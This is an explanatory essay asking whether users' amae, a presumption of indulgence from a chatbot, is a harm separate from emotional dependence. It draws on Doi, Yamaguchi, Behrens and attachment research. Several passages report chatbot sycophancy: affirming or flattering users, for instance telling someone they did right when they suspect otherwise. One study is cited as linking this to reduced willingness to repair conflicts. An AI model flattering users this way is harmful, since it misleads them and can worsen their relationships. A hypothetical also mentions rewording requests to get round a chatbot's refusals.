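# Whether expecting indulgence from a chatbot (amae) is a separate harm from emotional dependence

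## What the question is and what an answer would need

Amae (the verb is amaeru) is a Japanese word for relying on someone while presuming that they will indulge a request or behaviour that would normally be out of place. Examples include a child who can walk but whines to be carried, and a husband who acts helpless and babyish to avoid the washing-up. The psychoanalyst Takeo Doi made this everyday word into a psychological concept in a 1971 book, published in English in 1973 as *The Anatomy of Dependence*.

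People now also lean on chatbots, which answer at any hour and seldom refuse. Researchers concerned about the emotional effects mostly study emotional dependence, which means needing a person or system for emotional comfort so much that its absence causes distress or the need crowds out other things. Whether expecting indulgence from a chatbot, as in amae, carries a different risk, and whether the usual questionnaires would detect it, are open questions. No published study appears to have measured amae towards chatbots. For now, any answer has to be inferred from findings about amae between people and findings about chatbots.

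### Two users of the same chatbot

Nora and Ben are invented. They use the same chatbot most evenings.

Nora tells a chatbot about her day and feels calmer afterwards. When the service goes down, she can't settle and keeps reloading the page. She has read that the company may retire the model she talks to, and that frightens her.

Ben hardly minds when his chatbot is down. He opens a rival product or watches television. But while he is using the chatbot, he expects it to take his side against his sister, find an excuse for the birthday he forgot, put up with his swearing, and never bring any of it up again. It would not occur to him that he owes it anything. He may well be right, since it is software, but the habit could harm him and the people who live with him.

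Nora and Ben both have rough counterparts among real users. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational risks in AI companionship, describes people who had grown used to a certain kind of attention from their AI companion and suffered when its behaviour changed. Their situation is close to Nora's. Ben resembles a participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of how young adults in the US use chatbots to cope with emotions. This participant would consult the chatbot before confronting someone ("ChatGPT agrees, and I feel more confident") and then suggest to the other person that they ask it together. The resemblance is limited, because he may have thought the chatbot a fair judge, in which case he was not presuming on its indulgence.

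### Attachment and emotional dependence

Nora's case belongs to attachment research. Attachment is a bond to a particular figure, and it has four functions. I-LABS's *Features of Attachment Bond*, a teaching page from the University of Washington, illustrates them with small children and their caregivers. A toddler at a playgroup tries to stay near her mother (proximity maintenance). If a toy makes a startling noise, she runs and hides behind her mother (safe haven). While her mother is in the room, she feels confident enough to explore the toys and the other children (secure base). If her mother leaves, she becomes upset (separation distress).

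None of this is unhealthy in a toddler or an adult. Attachment becomes emotional dependence only when the need grows so strong that absence is hard to bear or it displaces other things in life. Researchers also measure the two differently. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The trial measured emotional dependence by how distressed participants felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it.

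Researchers disagree about whether people form true attachments to chatbots. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that users of AI companions show all four markers of attachment, while conceding that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which concluded that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Nora's half of the comparison is therefore also unsettled.

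Ben is easier to classify. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) keeps an old requirement of attachment theory, that an attachment figure must be hard to replace. If a matched stranger would do just as well, there is no attachment. Ben changes chatbots without hesitation, so by that standard he is not attached to this one, though he may relate to it in some other way.

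Two more terms relate to Nora's case. Attachment anxiety is a lasting tendency to worry that people one is close to will reject or abandon one. Role-taking is a user's sense that the chatbot has needs and feelings which the user must look after. Fang and colleagues note that earlier research often found role-taking in people who were emotionally dependent on Replika, an app that sells AI companions. Role-taking is nearly the opposite of Ben's attitude, because someone who feels guilty about logging off believes they have obligations in the relationship.

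### Companions, assistants and sycophancy

People buy or use companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, mainly for company, friendship or romance. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT will talk about anything, including its user's feelings, but its makers sell it as an assistant. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) examined relationships with both types and found that their uses overlap. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), defines them partly as systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which a chatbot sold as an assistant may also be. Nora and Ben could therefore be using either type, and we could not tell them apart by knowing which.

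Sycophancy is a chatbot's excessive agreement with, or approval of, the user. A chatbot can be sycophantic without agreeing with anything the user has claimed. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "social sycophancy" to mean a general affirmation of the person. In its example, a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the chatbot both contradicts and flatters them by replying that they did what was right for them.

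Sycophancy describes the chatbot's output, while amae describes what the user presumes. They can occur together, but each can also occur without the other. A sycophantic chatbot can flatter someone who wanted honest criticism, and Ben can go on presuming that a rather blunt chatbot will give way if he pushes. Indulgence is also broader than agreement, since it means accepting any request or behaviour that the other party could reasonably have refused or objected to, including the swearing.

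### Amae is not in itself a disorder

In Japanese usage, amae is not inherently a problem that needs treatment, though English readers may assume so when they see it described as a kind of dependence. The International Psychoanalytical Association's dictionary entry, *Amae*, traces the word to an adjective for a sweet taste. People show amae to parents, but also to close friends, spouses, teammates, teachers and bosses. Others often take it as a sign that the relationship is strong and sound, but they sometimes see it as immaturity or a sense of entitlement, so the word can also be a reproach.

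Doi thought amae was a normal part of childhood, and Science News' *Beg Your Indulgence* reports his view that its absence could damage a child. In *Further Clarifications of the Concept of Amae in Relation to Dependence* (2004), the social psychologist Susumu Yamaguchi observes that psychologically healthy Japanese adults show amae too. He explains that it lets a less powerful person get something done through a more powerful one without open conflict.

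Whether a request is amae also depends on the setting. In Yamaguchi's best example, a ten-year-old who asks his mother to dress him is asking for indulgence, because ten-year-olds can dress themselves. If he has a broken arm, the same request is reasonable. Much of what people ask of chatbots is likewise reasonable in its setting. Asking for a fifth draft of an email might try a colleague's patience, but the software is made to produce drafts, so a user who expects a fifth one is not presuming on anyone. Ben's behaviour looks like amae only where he expects the chatbot to excuse him and put up with him when it could fairly object.

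IPA's *Inter-Regional Encyclopedic Dictionary of Psychoanalysis* quotes a 1989 text in which Doi distinguished roughly good and bad kinds of amae. The good kind is childlike and restful, sure of a willing recipient, while the bad kind is childish and demanding because it is unsure of one. A chatbot that hardly ever refuses is about as sure a recipient as anyone could find, so Doi's scheme might put Ben on the good side, which complicates the case for worrying about him. But Doi was writing about human recipients, who can decide to stop indulging someone, as a mother does when she dresses her ten-year-old one morning and tells him the next that he is too old for it.

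### The hypothesis

Ben's pattern can be called amae-style dependence, which means habitually relying on a chatbot while presuming it will accept whatever the user asks and ask nothing back. The hypothesis is that this may harm Ben in a way that scales designed for cases like Nora's do not detect.

Cheong, Chen and colleagues describe a similar idea, without the Japanese word, in *Emotional Reliance on AI*, their report on a tutorial they held with thirteen researchers at a 2025 AI safety workshop. They argue that friends who listen to our complaints eventually push back, and that by noticing this we learn empathy and take responsibility for how we affect people. A chatbot is endlessly kind while the user "bears no obligation to reciprocate", so someone who gets used to it may lose some of that attentiveness. The mechanism is plausible but speculative, because the tutorial collected opinions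 and did not observe anyone losing empathy.

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use. They found a common thread they call the "AI Genie", which is that users can get exactly what they want with minimal effort. This seems to describe Ben too, but he could easily do without the chatbot, whereas the people in the sample described themselves as hooked. Many could not stop thinking about the chatbot, and some had tried to quit and relapsed.

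In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and sorted them into three strands: addiction or compulsive use, over-reliance on AI for thinking, and psychological and emotional dependence. Presumed indulgence is not among them. Researchers may have overlooked it, but it is equally possible that there is little to find, or that one of the existing strands already covers it under another name.

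### Three tests

Psychologists call it a jangle fallacy when researchers give a new name to something they already measure and then treat it as a discovery. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* illustrates this with "grit" and "conscientiousness", two labels in personality research that can refer to the same trait. The risk is obvious with an imported word like amae, because the foreign name makes the idea feel new before anyone has checked whether it is.

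*Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline* (Blötner, 2025) refines a list of ten criteria for detecting such cases. The criteria include how similar the definitions are, how strongly the measures correlate, and whether each measure predicts important outcomes that the other does not. For Ben's case, three tests are essential: separability, harm and measurement.

The separability test is whether people can be high on amae-style dependence and low on emotional dependence, and the other way round. Evidence that two scales measure different things is called discriminant validity. Nora and Ben show only that the combination is imaginable. Doi himself might have doubted that the two are separable. According to the Japanese publication EN-ICHI, he wrote that attachment, suitably translated, is "nearly indistinguishable from amae", though attachment researchers disagree. Ben's calm may also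 be misleading, because perhaps he has never gone a month without a chatbot and would react as Nora does if he had to.

If almost everyone who presumes indulgence from a chatbot is also distressed without it, amae-style dependence is a subtype of emotional dependence and not a separate harm, even if it passes the other tests. It might still be worth describing, as doctors describe varieties of one illness. A weak correlation between the two patterns would not matter much, since nearly everything in psychology correlates a little with everything else.

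An answer would also need to show that the pattern causes a harm that emotional dependence does not explain. Ben might become slower to apologise, for example, or worse at taking no for an answer. The fair comparison is between people who are equally dependent emotionally but differ in how much indulgence they presume. Even then, causation could run the other way, because people who were already self-centred may be the ones who treat chatbots like this. Experiments can help, but the existing ones address a related question. Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair a quarrel, but they varied the chatbot's behaviour, not how much indulgence users presumed.

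If the pattern is separable but causes no problems for Ben or those around him, it is a harmless habit. People shout at printers and remain civil to their families. Shen and colleagues, who believe chatbot addiction exists, still caution against treating everyday behaviour as pathology, and that caution applies even more to someone who reports no trouble.

The measurement test is whether existing scales fail to detect the pattern. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the average score for emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ben would honestly answer that he feels no distress when the chatbot is unavailable, so he would presumably score near the bottom, like a typical participant. This is an inference from how the scale works, and it covers only one scale. He would also have to score low on questionnaires about addiction and over-reliance before anyone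 could say that existing scales miss the pattern.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults perceive AI dependence, compared dependent with non-dependent participants and found that several existing scale items did not separate them. On "I find it difficult to control my use of AI chatbots", the median answer was 1 out of 4 in both groups. This is a reason to distrust the scales, but it does not show that they miss presumed indulgence.

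A harm can be real even if existing scales already detect it, so harm and measurement need separate tests. Suppose Ben's habit damages his relationships and emotional dependence plays no part, but a standard questionnaire on problematic use already flags him. The verdict is then "already measured", even though the harm is real. A new scale would have to show incremental validity, meaning that it predicts an outcome beyond what existing scales already predict, and in this case it would add nothing.

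Researchers can wrongly merge two concepts or wrongly separate them, and Blötner points out that both mistakes do damage. If amae were wrongly merged with emotional dependence, a useful distinction would be lost and nobody would be looking for whatever is happening to Ben. Wrongly separating them would mean spending years studying one thing twice, and psychology would have adopted a Japanese term for what is only rudeness to software.

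## How to define amae so that it can be recognised

Two observers reading Ben's chats would have to agree on which requests were amae before they could count them, but researchers have struggled to agree on what amae is. Fifty years after *The Anatomy of Dependence* came out, Tsuchizawa and Matsuura, in *What is Amae?*, still found the definition unclear and thought researchers lacked a common base for discussing it. Kazuko Behrens, a developmental psychologist who grew up in Japan, had complained in *A Multifaceted View of the Concept of Amae* (2004) that many scholars had offered their own version without much attempt at a synthesis, and that non-Japanese scholars had often added confusion.

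Some of the disagreement arises because Doi wanted to describe a feeling and explain where it comes from, while social psychologists such as Yamaguchi wanted a rule for identifying instances of amae. Doi's account describes the feeling well but works poorly as such a rule.

### Doi's account

Doi went to the United States as a young man, suffered culture shock, and concluded from his later work with patients that amae was crucial to understanding Japanese psychology. Morita (2011), in *Amae and Belonging*, traces the idea to a paper Doi published in 1956, fifteen years before his book on amae.

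According to Doi, a baby does not show amae until it has realised that its mother exists apart from it, because only then can it seek her out. Japanese speakers say that a baby at this stage, long before it can talk, is already doing amaeru. Doi described the baby's condition as helplessness and a desire to be loved. According to the IPA's dictionary, however, Bethelard and Young-Bruehl think the expectation of loving indulgence is there from birth.

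The psychoanalyst Michael Balint described a similar wish in 1935. In psychoanalytic writing, an "object" is usually the person a feeling concerns, so Balint called the wish to receive love "passive object love" and the wish to give it "active object love". He thought the passive wish came first, and that a child who receives enough love may start to give some, at first in order to get more. He also complained that European languages were too poor to tell the two apart. In the encyclopedia entry *Amae, Concept of*, Doi quotes this complaint and names passive object love as the idea closest in meaning to amae. Japanese has an everyday verb for the passive wish, amaeru. *Discovering Cherishment*, a book chapter on the Powell's website, reproduces a later passage in which Balint cites a 1962 paper by Doi and explains amaeru as wishing or expecting to be loved.

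Doi thought that amae starts in infancy but can continue into adulthood. He applied the word whenever an adult behaves towards another as if the two were close, somewhat like a baby and its mother. Morita explains that, on this view, Western societies treat a child's dependence as a phase to outgrow, whereas Japanese adults keep it and learn to balance it against autonomy.

In a 1990 conference talk, Doi defined amaeru as "to depend and presume upon another's love or bask in another's indulgence". This is hard for an observer to apply, because presuming is an expectation and basking is an enjoyment, and a person can do either without showing it. Doi also said that people convey the feeling without words. He matched amae to a long list of psychoanalytic ideas, including Freud's "affectionate current" (the tender part of love, as opposed to the sensual part) and Heinz Kohut's idea that people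 need others to hold their sense of self together. Doi considered it a strength of amae that it could bridge so many concepts. But an observer who accepted all these equivalences would find amae in almost every close relationship, and could not tell Ben from Nora.

Doi's 1989 distinction between good and bad amae is more helpful, because it depends on whether the person feels sure of a willing recipient. He based it partly on how Japanese speakers use the word. Amae mainly means the contentment a person feels when someone else meets their need for love. Speakers also use it for the need itself, because nobody can always count on another's love, and people feel the need most keenly when it goes unmet.

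A girl who climbs onto her father's lap without checking whether he is busy shows amae in Doi's sense. Her brother, who whines and tugs at their father's sleeve because he is on the phone, shows it too. The girl is restful because she is sure of her father, while the boy becomes wilful and demanding because he is unsure of him. The IPA's dictionary links the boy's kind of amae to narcissism and to what Balint called malignant regression, in which a patient's childlike demands on the analyst keep growing.

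The girl is much easier to miss than the boy. A researcher who used demanding behaviour as the sign of amae would mostly find people who doubt they will get what they want, and would miss those who take it for granted.

### Yamaguchi's two conditions

Yamaguchi accepted an existing description of amae as presuming on others for indulgence, but thought it too broad. He defined it as "presumed acceptance of one's inappropriate behavior or request", and required both the presumption and the inappropriateness. Behaviour can be inappropriate for someone's age, physical condition or social role. A ten-year-old who wants his mother to dress him is behaving inappropriately unless his arm is broken. He can presume that she will agree because she is well disposed towards him. Asking a stranger would not be amae, because he could hardly presume that the stranger would agree.

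Marshall gives an adult example of amae in *Attachment and Amae in Japanese Romantic Relationships*. Hiroko is tired after work and doesn't want to walk 20 minutes home. She phones her husband, Nobu, and asks him to pick her up, although she knows that he has had a long day too and would have to drive through heavy traffic. She asks because she expects him to say yes, and he does. This would not be amae if she had sprained her ankle, because it would then be an ordinary request for help, or if she had expected him to refuse.

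Yamaguchi checked the definition against ordinary usage. Participants read 20 short scenarios in which someone does something inappropriate and said whether they would call it amae. In versions where the character presumed that the other person would accept the behaviour, 87% of participants called it amae, compared with 59% in versions that gave no information about this and 42% in versions where the character did not presume acceptance.

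A gap of 45 percentage points is good evidence that presumption matters to how people use the word. The middle figure makes sense if some readers inferred the presumption. But if presumption were strictly necessary, the 42% should have been close to zero. This may be because, as Doi noticed, speakers also say amae when someone wants indulgence but cannot count on it. Yamaguchi does not discuss the point. He calls the result "initial evidence" and does not report how many people took part.

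The study also tested only half of the definition. Every scenario contained an inappropriate act, so the results cannot show whether people would use the word "amae" for an appropriate request, such as the one made by the boy with the broken arm.

### Suspending the rules

It is hard to see what is inappropriate about Hiroko's request. She can make it because she and Nobu are married, and that closeness seems to make it acceptable.

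*AMAE as Metalanguage*, Taketomo's 1986 critique of Doi's theory, suggests a solution. *Day-to-Day Experiences of Amae in Japanese Romantic Relationships* (Marshall, Chuong and Aikawa) reports its idea that, in amae, people who are close temporarily suspend the codes of appropriate behaviour. The codes still exist and both people know them. Nobu may well find the request excessive, but he does not take offence, as he might if a colleague had asked. A metalanguage is a language for talking about language, and a babyish voice or a theatrical sigh could serve as one here by showing the other person how to take the request. Salman Akhtar's 2009 dictionary of psychoanalysis, which IPA's editors quote, similarly defines amae as an intermittent, recurring interaction in which people set propriety aside to give and receive affectionate support.

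On this view amae takes two people, whereas Yamaguchi's conditions concern only what one person does and expects. Amae also ends once the indulgence becomes routine. If Nobu drove Hiroko home every evening, the lift would become an arrangement and she would no longer be asking for anything unusual. Habitual amae is therefore a slightly awkward idea, which makes Ben's case less clear because he leans on his chatbot most evenings. His behaviour might still count as amae if he follows the rules elsewhere that he sets aside with the chatbot, for example if he would never swear at a colleague the way he swears at it.

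### Behrens's five kinds

Behrens thought that amae really differs from one setting to another, and she divided it into five kinds by context and phase of life (infancy, childhood and adulthood). According to Science News, she drew heavily on interviews with 40 mothers of preschool children in one Japanese city, 13 other people living in Japan, and 10 people who had grown up in Japan and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area.

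| Kind | Who does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affectionate | People of all ages | A small child playfully acts helpless so that her mother will cuddle her |
| Manipulative | Children and adults | A preschooler turns clingy when his mother attends to a sibling |
| Bartering | Children and adults | Friends lend each other class notes and take each other's side in fights |
| Between people of unequal power | Adults | Students hint to a professor that their summer job prospects are bleak, expecting him to help |
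| Towards acquaintances | Adults | A woman gets someone who knows her husband to translate a letter to her lover |

Yamaguchi's conditions fit most of these kinds of amae, some better than others. The bartering kind probably does not always meet the first condition, since friends who swap class notes are hardly behaving inappropriately.

The case of the woman with the letter raises a different problem, which is that people can presume on someone's manners as well as on their affection. The translator told Behrens that it was "definitely amae", referring to the presumption that she would keep quiet about the affair. Both of Yamaguchi's conditions hold. But he explains the presumption by the other person's goodwill, and the translator had shown little of it, since she had been reluctant even to help with a tax form earlier. The wife could rely on her silence because exposing the affair would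 have been an unacceptable breach of social harmony.

### Whether amae is one-sided

A common worry about chatbots is that the user gives nothing back. If giving nothing back were part of amae, Ben would be an unusually clear example of it.

Doi would have objected, judging by a 2007 postscript to his book, which EN-ICHI quotes. He was surprised that Japanese people had come to associate the word only with "one-sided pampering or childish selfishness", and insisted that he had never meant either. The postscript makes Doi's intended meaning clear, but it also suggests that usage had moved away from that meaning, so a definition that follows usage may differ from his.

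Other psychoanalysts have put even more emphasis on mutuality. In 1998, Daniel Freeman called amae an "interactive mutual regression in the service of the ego", meaning that both people temporarily fall back into more childlike behaviour and are stronger for it. The IPA's dictionary adds that the seemingly dependent person sometimes starts the exchange mainly for the other's benefit. A child may cling because he senses that his anxious mother needs reassurance, and a capable adult daughter may ask her ageing father for help so that he can feel useful.

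Japanese also has a separate verb, amayakasu, for providing the indulgence. Marshall and colleagues point out that either person can begin, so the provider may offer indulgence without being asked. They also cite a 1995 study by Kim and Yamaguchi in which Japanese adults said they felt "lonely and sad" when they wanted to request or provide amae but could not. This suggests that people who want to provide amae do not usually see it as being exploited.

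In 2006 Niiya, Ellsworth and Yamaguchi published an experiment on how people react to such a request. Japanese and North American participants read scenarios in which a friend asked them for an inappropriate favour, asked for nothing, or asked someone else for the favour. Both groups felt more positive emotion, and thought the friend felt closer to them, when the friend asked them than in the other two cases. The comparison with the friend who asked someone else is more informative, because the friend had the same need in both cases and only the choice of helper differed. So people seem to like being the one a friend feels able to impose on. However, the participants only imagined being asked, and none of them had to do the favour.

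Many people also indulge others unhappily. While Behrens was working as a banker for the New York subsidiaries of Japanese firms, a male supervisor asked her to drop her own work and serve tea to some visiting Japanese businessmen, explaining that they were used to having women wait on them. She complied, but years later she still resented the men's assumption that she would agree, "because they always got away with it". She would happily have served tea to friends at home.

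This may have been amae or simply a boss using his rank. The supervisor did not need Behrens's affection, and he was the more powerful of the two, whereas Yamaguchi usually has in mind a weaker person who gets something done through a stronger one. But the request was out of place for a banker and he presumed that she would accept it, so both conditions hold. Behrens herself counted it as amae.

Marriage may be a more common example of lopsided amae. Marshall and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Onishi and Gjerde of how closely Japanese married couples kept to a pattern in which husbands ask for indulgence and wives provide it. Keeping to the pattern went with greater attachment and security in the marriage among securely attached husbands, but with less among wives. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the wives may have resented the demands and wanted some indulgence themselves. This does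 not contradict the experiment with the imagined friend, because an imposition that is flattering once may not be when it is repeated many times, particularly if the same person always imposes.

The giver's view of the motive matters as well. According to Marshall, people who think a partner is asking in order to be close tend to feel valued and needed. If they think the partner is merely using them, they may feel manipulated and go along out of obligation.

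Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two meanings of "one-sided". It can mean that the person who asks offers no repayment, or that the person who gives gets nothing out of it. Hiroko's request is one-sided only in the first sense. She offers Nobu no petrol money and no promise of a lift in return, but he is pleased that she needs him and that she rang him rather than a colleague. Friends who swap class notes do expect repayment. Behrens got neither repayment nor pleasure from serving the tea. Since people call all of these amae, a definition cannot require that it be one-sided in either sense. When 30 Japanese student couples kept diaries for two weeks, more amae went with better relationships and less conflict, which would be surprising if one partner were usually getting nothing.

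Ben expects his chatbot to take his side against his sister. Behrens's school friends expect the same of each other, but each will have to do it for the other sooner or later. Ben will never have to do it for his chatbot, because it has no family to fall out with.

### Whether amae is peculiar to Japan

If only Japanese people showed amae, the concept would be of little use for describing chatbot users outside Japan. Doi has a reputation for claiming something like this. Takamatsu and Takai call amae perhaps the most widely known theory in *nihonjinron*, a popular genre of writing about what makes the Japanese distinctive.

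Doi's own position was more qualified. Takaya's *Amae and Freedom in Everyday Language* quotes him as saying that amae is "peculiar to the Japanese language" as a word but "basically common to mankind" as a psychological phenomenon. His further claim that amae is the key to Japanese psychology and runs through the country's social structure was more contentious.

Marshall and colleagues, drawing on Gjerde, set out the main criticism. Japanese culture varies and changes over time, and Japanese became a standard national language only in the Meiji period, which ended in 1912. So the critics see no reason to treat the vocabulary of amae as an ancient expression of a national psychology. The linguistic part of this argument seems weaker than the rest, since people could have used the word long before the language was standardised. But the argument makes it harder to infer a nation's character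 from its vocabulary.

The lack of a word for amae in another language does little to show that its speakers don't have the feeling. English has partial translations, including "spoiled", "babyish" and the British slang "mardy", but they are all unflattering and miss the usually positive sense of the Japanese. *Amae en emosjon som bare finnes i Japan* (2015), a Norwegian review, suggests that Norwegian readers can recognise the feeling without a name for it, though the standard examples may not make them feel it. A mother whose 30-year-old son asks for help with the cleaning may be glad to help, or she may be irritated and worry that he has still not taken charge of his life.

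Komatsu (2011), in *Attachment and Amae*, gave mothers in Japan and Britain a 39-item questionnaire about how they respond to four kinds of amae in their children, which she called pure, asking, frustrated and anxious. Japanese mothers were more tolerant of all four, and the gap was widest for the anxious kind. Komatsu also observed mothers and children at home and found that British children show amae too. She based the questionnaire on Japanese focus groups and an earlier study of amae, so she may have missed forms specific to Britain. Even so, the children's behaviour differed less between the two countries than the mothers' tolerance of it.

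In Niiya, Ellsworth and Yamaguchi's experiment, the American participants liked being imposed on about as reliably as the Japanese participants did, but only the Americans felt more in control when the friend asked them for a favour than when the friend did not. This fits the view of Fred Rothbaum, a psychologist who has studied attachment in Japan. He told Science News that amae is universal but has "a different prevalence and texture" in different cultures.

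Doi gave a reply of sorts at a 1994 conference in Kyoto. In the published version, *Discussion Paper* (1996), Doi grants that English can be used to describe the characteristics of Japanese behaviour, and says that words such as amae only make them more visible. This is a sensible defence of the word, but it doesn't defend the larger claims about Japanese society.

Chatbot users outside Japan can therefore show amae without having heard of it. But researchers would have to judge what is inappropriate by the standards of the people they are studying, because a request that a mother in Tokyo happily grants might seem cheeky to a mother in Edinburgh.

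### A working definition

Yamaguchi's definition of amae is the most useful for the question about chatbots. A person shows amae when their request or behaviour is out of place and they presume that the other party will indulge it. Researchers can check the first part by asking other people whether the request would be out of place, and the second by asking the person who made it what response they expected.

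Suppose Ben tells his chatbot to invent an excuse for the forgotten birthday and make it sound like his sister's fault. Observers would consider whether a friend could fairly have objected, and whether Ben expected any resistance. If he had to reword the request four times to get round refusals, he was probably no longer presuming acceptance by the later attempts, so those would not count as amae. This test does not settle whether a chatbot can indulge someone in the sense that a friend can.

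Doi might have counted them, because he also used the word for people who crave indulgence but doubt they will get it. The working definition excludes such people, including the boy tugging at his father's sleeve. This is its most serious omission, since Doi considered theirs the bad kind of amae. Researchers who adopt the definition should ask separately about users who demand indulgence without being sure of getting it, or they will miss some of the people most likely to be in trouble.

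The definition also does not require warmth. Behrens's supervisor meets it without any, and a psychoanalyst could fairly object that it omits the feeling that first interested Doi. But warmth is difficult to observe, and requiring it would exclude cases that Japanese speakers count as amae.

The definition also largely leaves out the person who indulges. A mother who coaxes her ten-year-old into letting her dress him is doing amayakasu, even though he has not presumed on her indulgence. A chatbot that flatters a user who never asked for it is a rough parallel, and the definition would not count that user as showing amae.

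Finally, the definition of amae does not mention repayment, whereas amae-style dependence includes the presumption that the chatbot will ask for nothing back. That presumption comes from concerns about chatbots and has no basis in the research on amae, where people often return the indulgence. Hiroko, for example, may well fetch Nobu another day. If users like Ben turn out to be harmed, researchers will still have to find out whether the harm comes from presuming on indulgence, which is amae, or from never having to return it.

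## How to tell amae from attachment and from dependence

Suppose a four-year-old tugs at his mother's skirt. Psychologists would call this attachment behaviour if something has frightened him, dependency if he cannot tie his shoelaces, and amae if he can walk but presumes that she will carry him. The tug looks the same in each case, but the working definition separates the cases by what he wants and expects. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether amae is a distinct concept or just a Japanese name for attachment or dependency.

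Dependency here means a general reliance on other people for help, attention and approval. It is broader than emotional dependence, because someone can rely heavily on others without becoming distressed when those people are away.

### Bowlby and Ainsworth on dependency

John Bowlby (1969), in *Attachment*, distinguished a child's attachment to his mother from his dependence on her. A newborn depends on his mother for everything but is not yet attached to her. Attachment does not show strongly until after six months, while dependence declines from birth as the child grows up. A child of two or three who is staying with strangers may still be strongly attached to his mother, although he does not depend on her at the time. Bowlby avoided the word "dependency", which came from psychologists who thought that a child becomes tied to his mother because she feeds him. He rejected that explanation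 as almost certainly false.

Bowlby gave more weight to another reason, which was that calling an adult dependent is usually a criticism, whereas people admire families whose members are attached to one another. This negative connotation hurt Doi's book in translation, because its English title was *The Anatomy of Dependence*. Behrens (2016), in *Reconsidering Attachment in Context of Culture*, thinks it understandable, given that title, that foreign scholars equated amae with dependence.

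In *Object Relations, Dependency, and Attachment* (1969), the psychologist Mary Ainsworth distinguished attachment from dependence. A dependent person wants help, attention or approval, and it matters little who provides it, whereas an attached person wants a particular individual. Attachments also last through long separations, while dependence rises and falls with the situation. She added that children form attachments while learning to do things for themselves, so attachment cannot simply mean helplessness.

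Amae does not fit neatly into either attachment or dependence. As in dependence, the person wants something done or tolerated. Only someone well disposed towards them can provide this, but they may know several such people. According to Marshall and colleagues, the Japanese adults in Kim and Yamaguchi's 1995 study said they experienced amae most often with their spouses, followed by their mothers and friends.

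Ben wants help and approval from his chatbot, and he is content to get them from a rival product. Ainsworth would probably have called that dependency. The hypothesis that his habit is something new therefore holds only if he is not attached to the chatbot and his habit also differs from ordinary dependency. The second condition is probably harder to show.

### Whether normal amae looks like insecure attachment

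Ainsworth also devised the Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure in which a mother twice leaves her infant and comes back. Researchers classify the infant mainly by how he behaves when she returns. In Behrens's description, secure infants go to their mothers if upset, settle quickly and return to their toys. Avoidant infants largely ignore their mothers. Insecure-ambivalent infants cling but cannot settle, and are often angry.

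Komatsu summarises the Japanese results. In a study of 60 infants in Sapporo in the 1980s, 68% were securely attached, 32% were ambivalent and none were avoidant. The worldwide figures are about 65%, 14% and 21%. An earlier study of 34 infants in Tokyo was much closer to the worldwide figures, with 18% ambivalent and 13% avoidant.

In *Attachment and Culture* (2000), Rothbaum, Weisz and colleagues argued that attachment theory was too Western to describe Japanese children well. They said that many typical signs of ambivalent attachment, which include exaggerated babyishness, clinging, helplessness and a failure to explore, are also characteristic of a normal amae relationship in Japan. They did not claim that most Japanese children are insecure. In a footnote, they pointed out that ambivalent people tend to be unsure whether their caregiver will be available and to have trouble controlling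 bad feelings, and that neither trait is at all common in Japan.

Someone who shows amae presumes that the other person will indulge them, while a child with an ambivalent attachment doubts it. Two children may therefore cling in the same way but expect nearly opposite things.

Rothbaum and colleagues also questioned whether the secure base is universal. Western researchers mostly judge it by how readily a child explores while his mother is nearby. In five studies, Japanese babies explored less than American ones. Rothbaum and colleagues suggest that attachment in Japan has more to do with depending on others and fitting in with them. They made a similar point about mothering. Ainsworth rated a mother more highly if she treated her baby as someone with a will of his own. American mothers tend to wait for the baby to signal what he wants, while Japanese mothers tend to anticipate it. Attachment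 researchers may therefore give a Japanese mother a lower rating for behavior that they consider smothering but she considers ordinary devotion.

Parts of this argument have not held up well. Behrens reports that Grossmann and Grossmann later re-scored the Sapporo infants and found that the separations had gone on much longer than they should when a baby is extremely distressed. Some of the infants behaved securely in other respects but could not recover. Japanese mothers in the 1980s rarely left a baby with anyone, so a procedure that Ainsworth meant to be mildly stressful was probably terrifying for them.

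Behrens also cites a 2013 study by Posada and colleagues, in which experts observed young children at home in nine cultures, including Japan, and found that the children used their mothers as a secure base. In 2007 Rothbaum and three colleagues interviewed Japanese and American mothers. Both groups linked security with being a desirable child, but the Americans connected it more with exploring and the Japanese more with accommodating other people. So the secure base probably exists in Japan, though it may not be what Japanese mothers care about most. This difference in emphasis gives little reason to treat amae and attachment as the same thing.

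### What lay people expect and what children do

Yamaguchi thought that people compared amae to ambivalent attachment because ambivalent children are dependent and people mistook amae for dependence. He and a colleague gave Japanese adults descriptions of secure and insecure children in the Strange Situation and asked how much amae each kind of child would show. The adults expected more amae from the secure children. They also associated desirable amae with secure children and undesirable amae with insecure ones.

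A second study used descriptions of adults and gave similar results. Among the insecure adults, participants expected the most amae from the "preoccupied" type, the adult counterpart of the ambivalent child.

This is weak evidence. Nobody in either study observed any amae. Yamaguchi cites the results as raw data held at his university, without giving sample sizes or ratings, and admits that the conclusion is tentative because it relies on lay perception. The finding about desirable amae is also close to circular, since people who read about a likeable, settled child will probably expect almost anything he does to be likeable.

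Komatsu observed children and assessed their attachment with a doll-play test. In both Japan and Britain, children classified as ambivalent or disorganised, two insecure types, tended to show more amae than secure children did. Mothers of insecure children also tended to be more tolerant of amae, perhaps because indulgence does the children no good or because these mothers had grown used to a clingy child.

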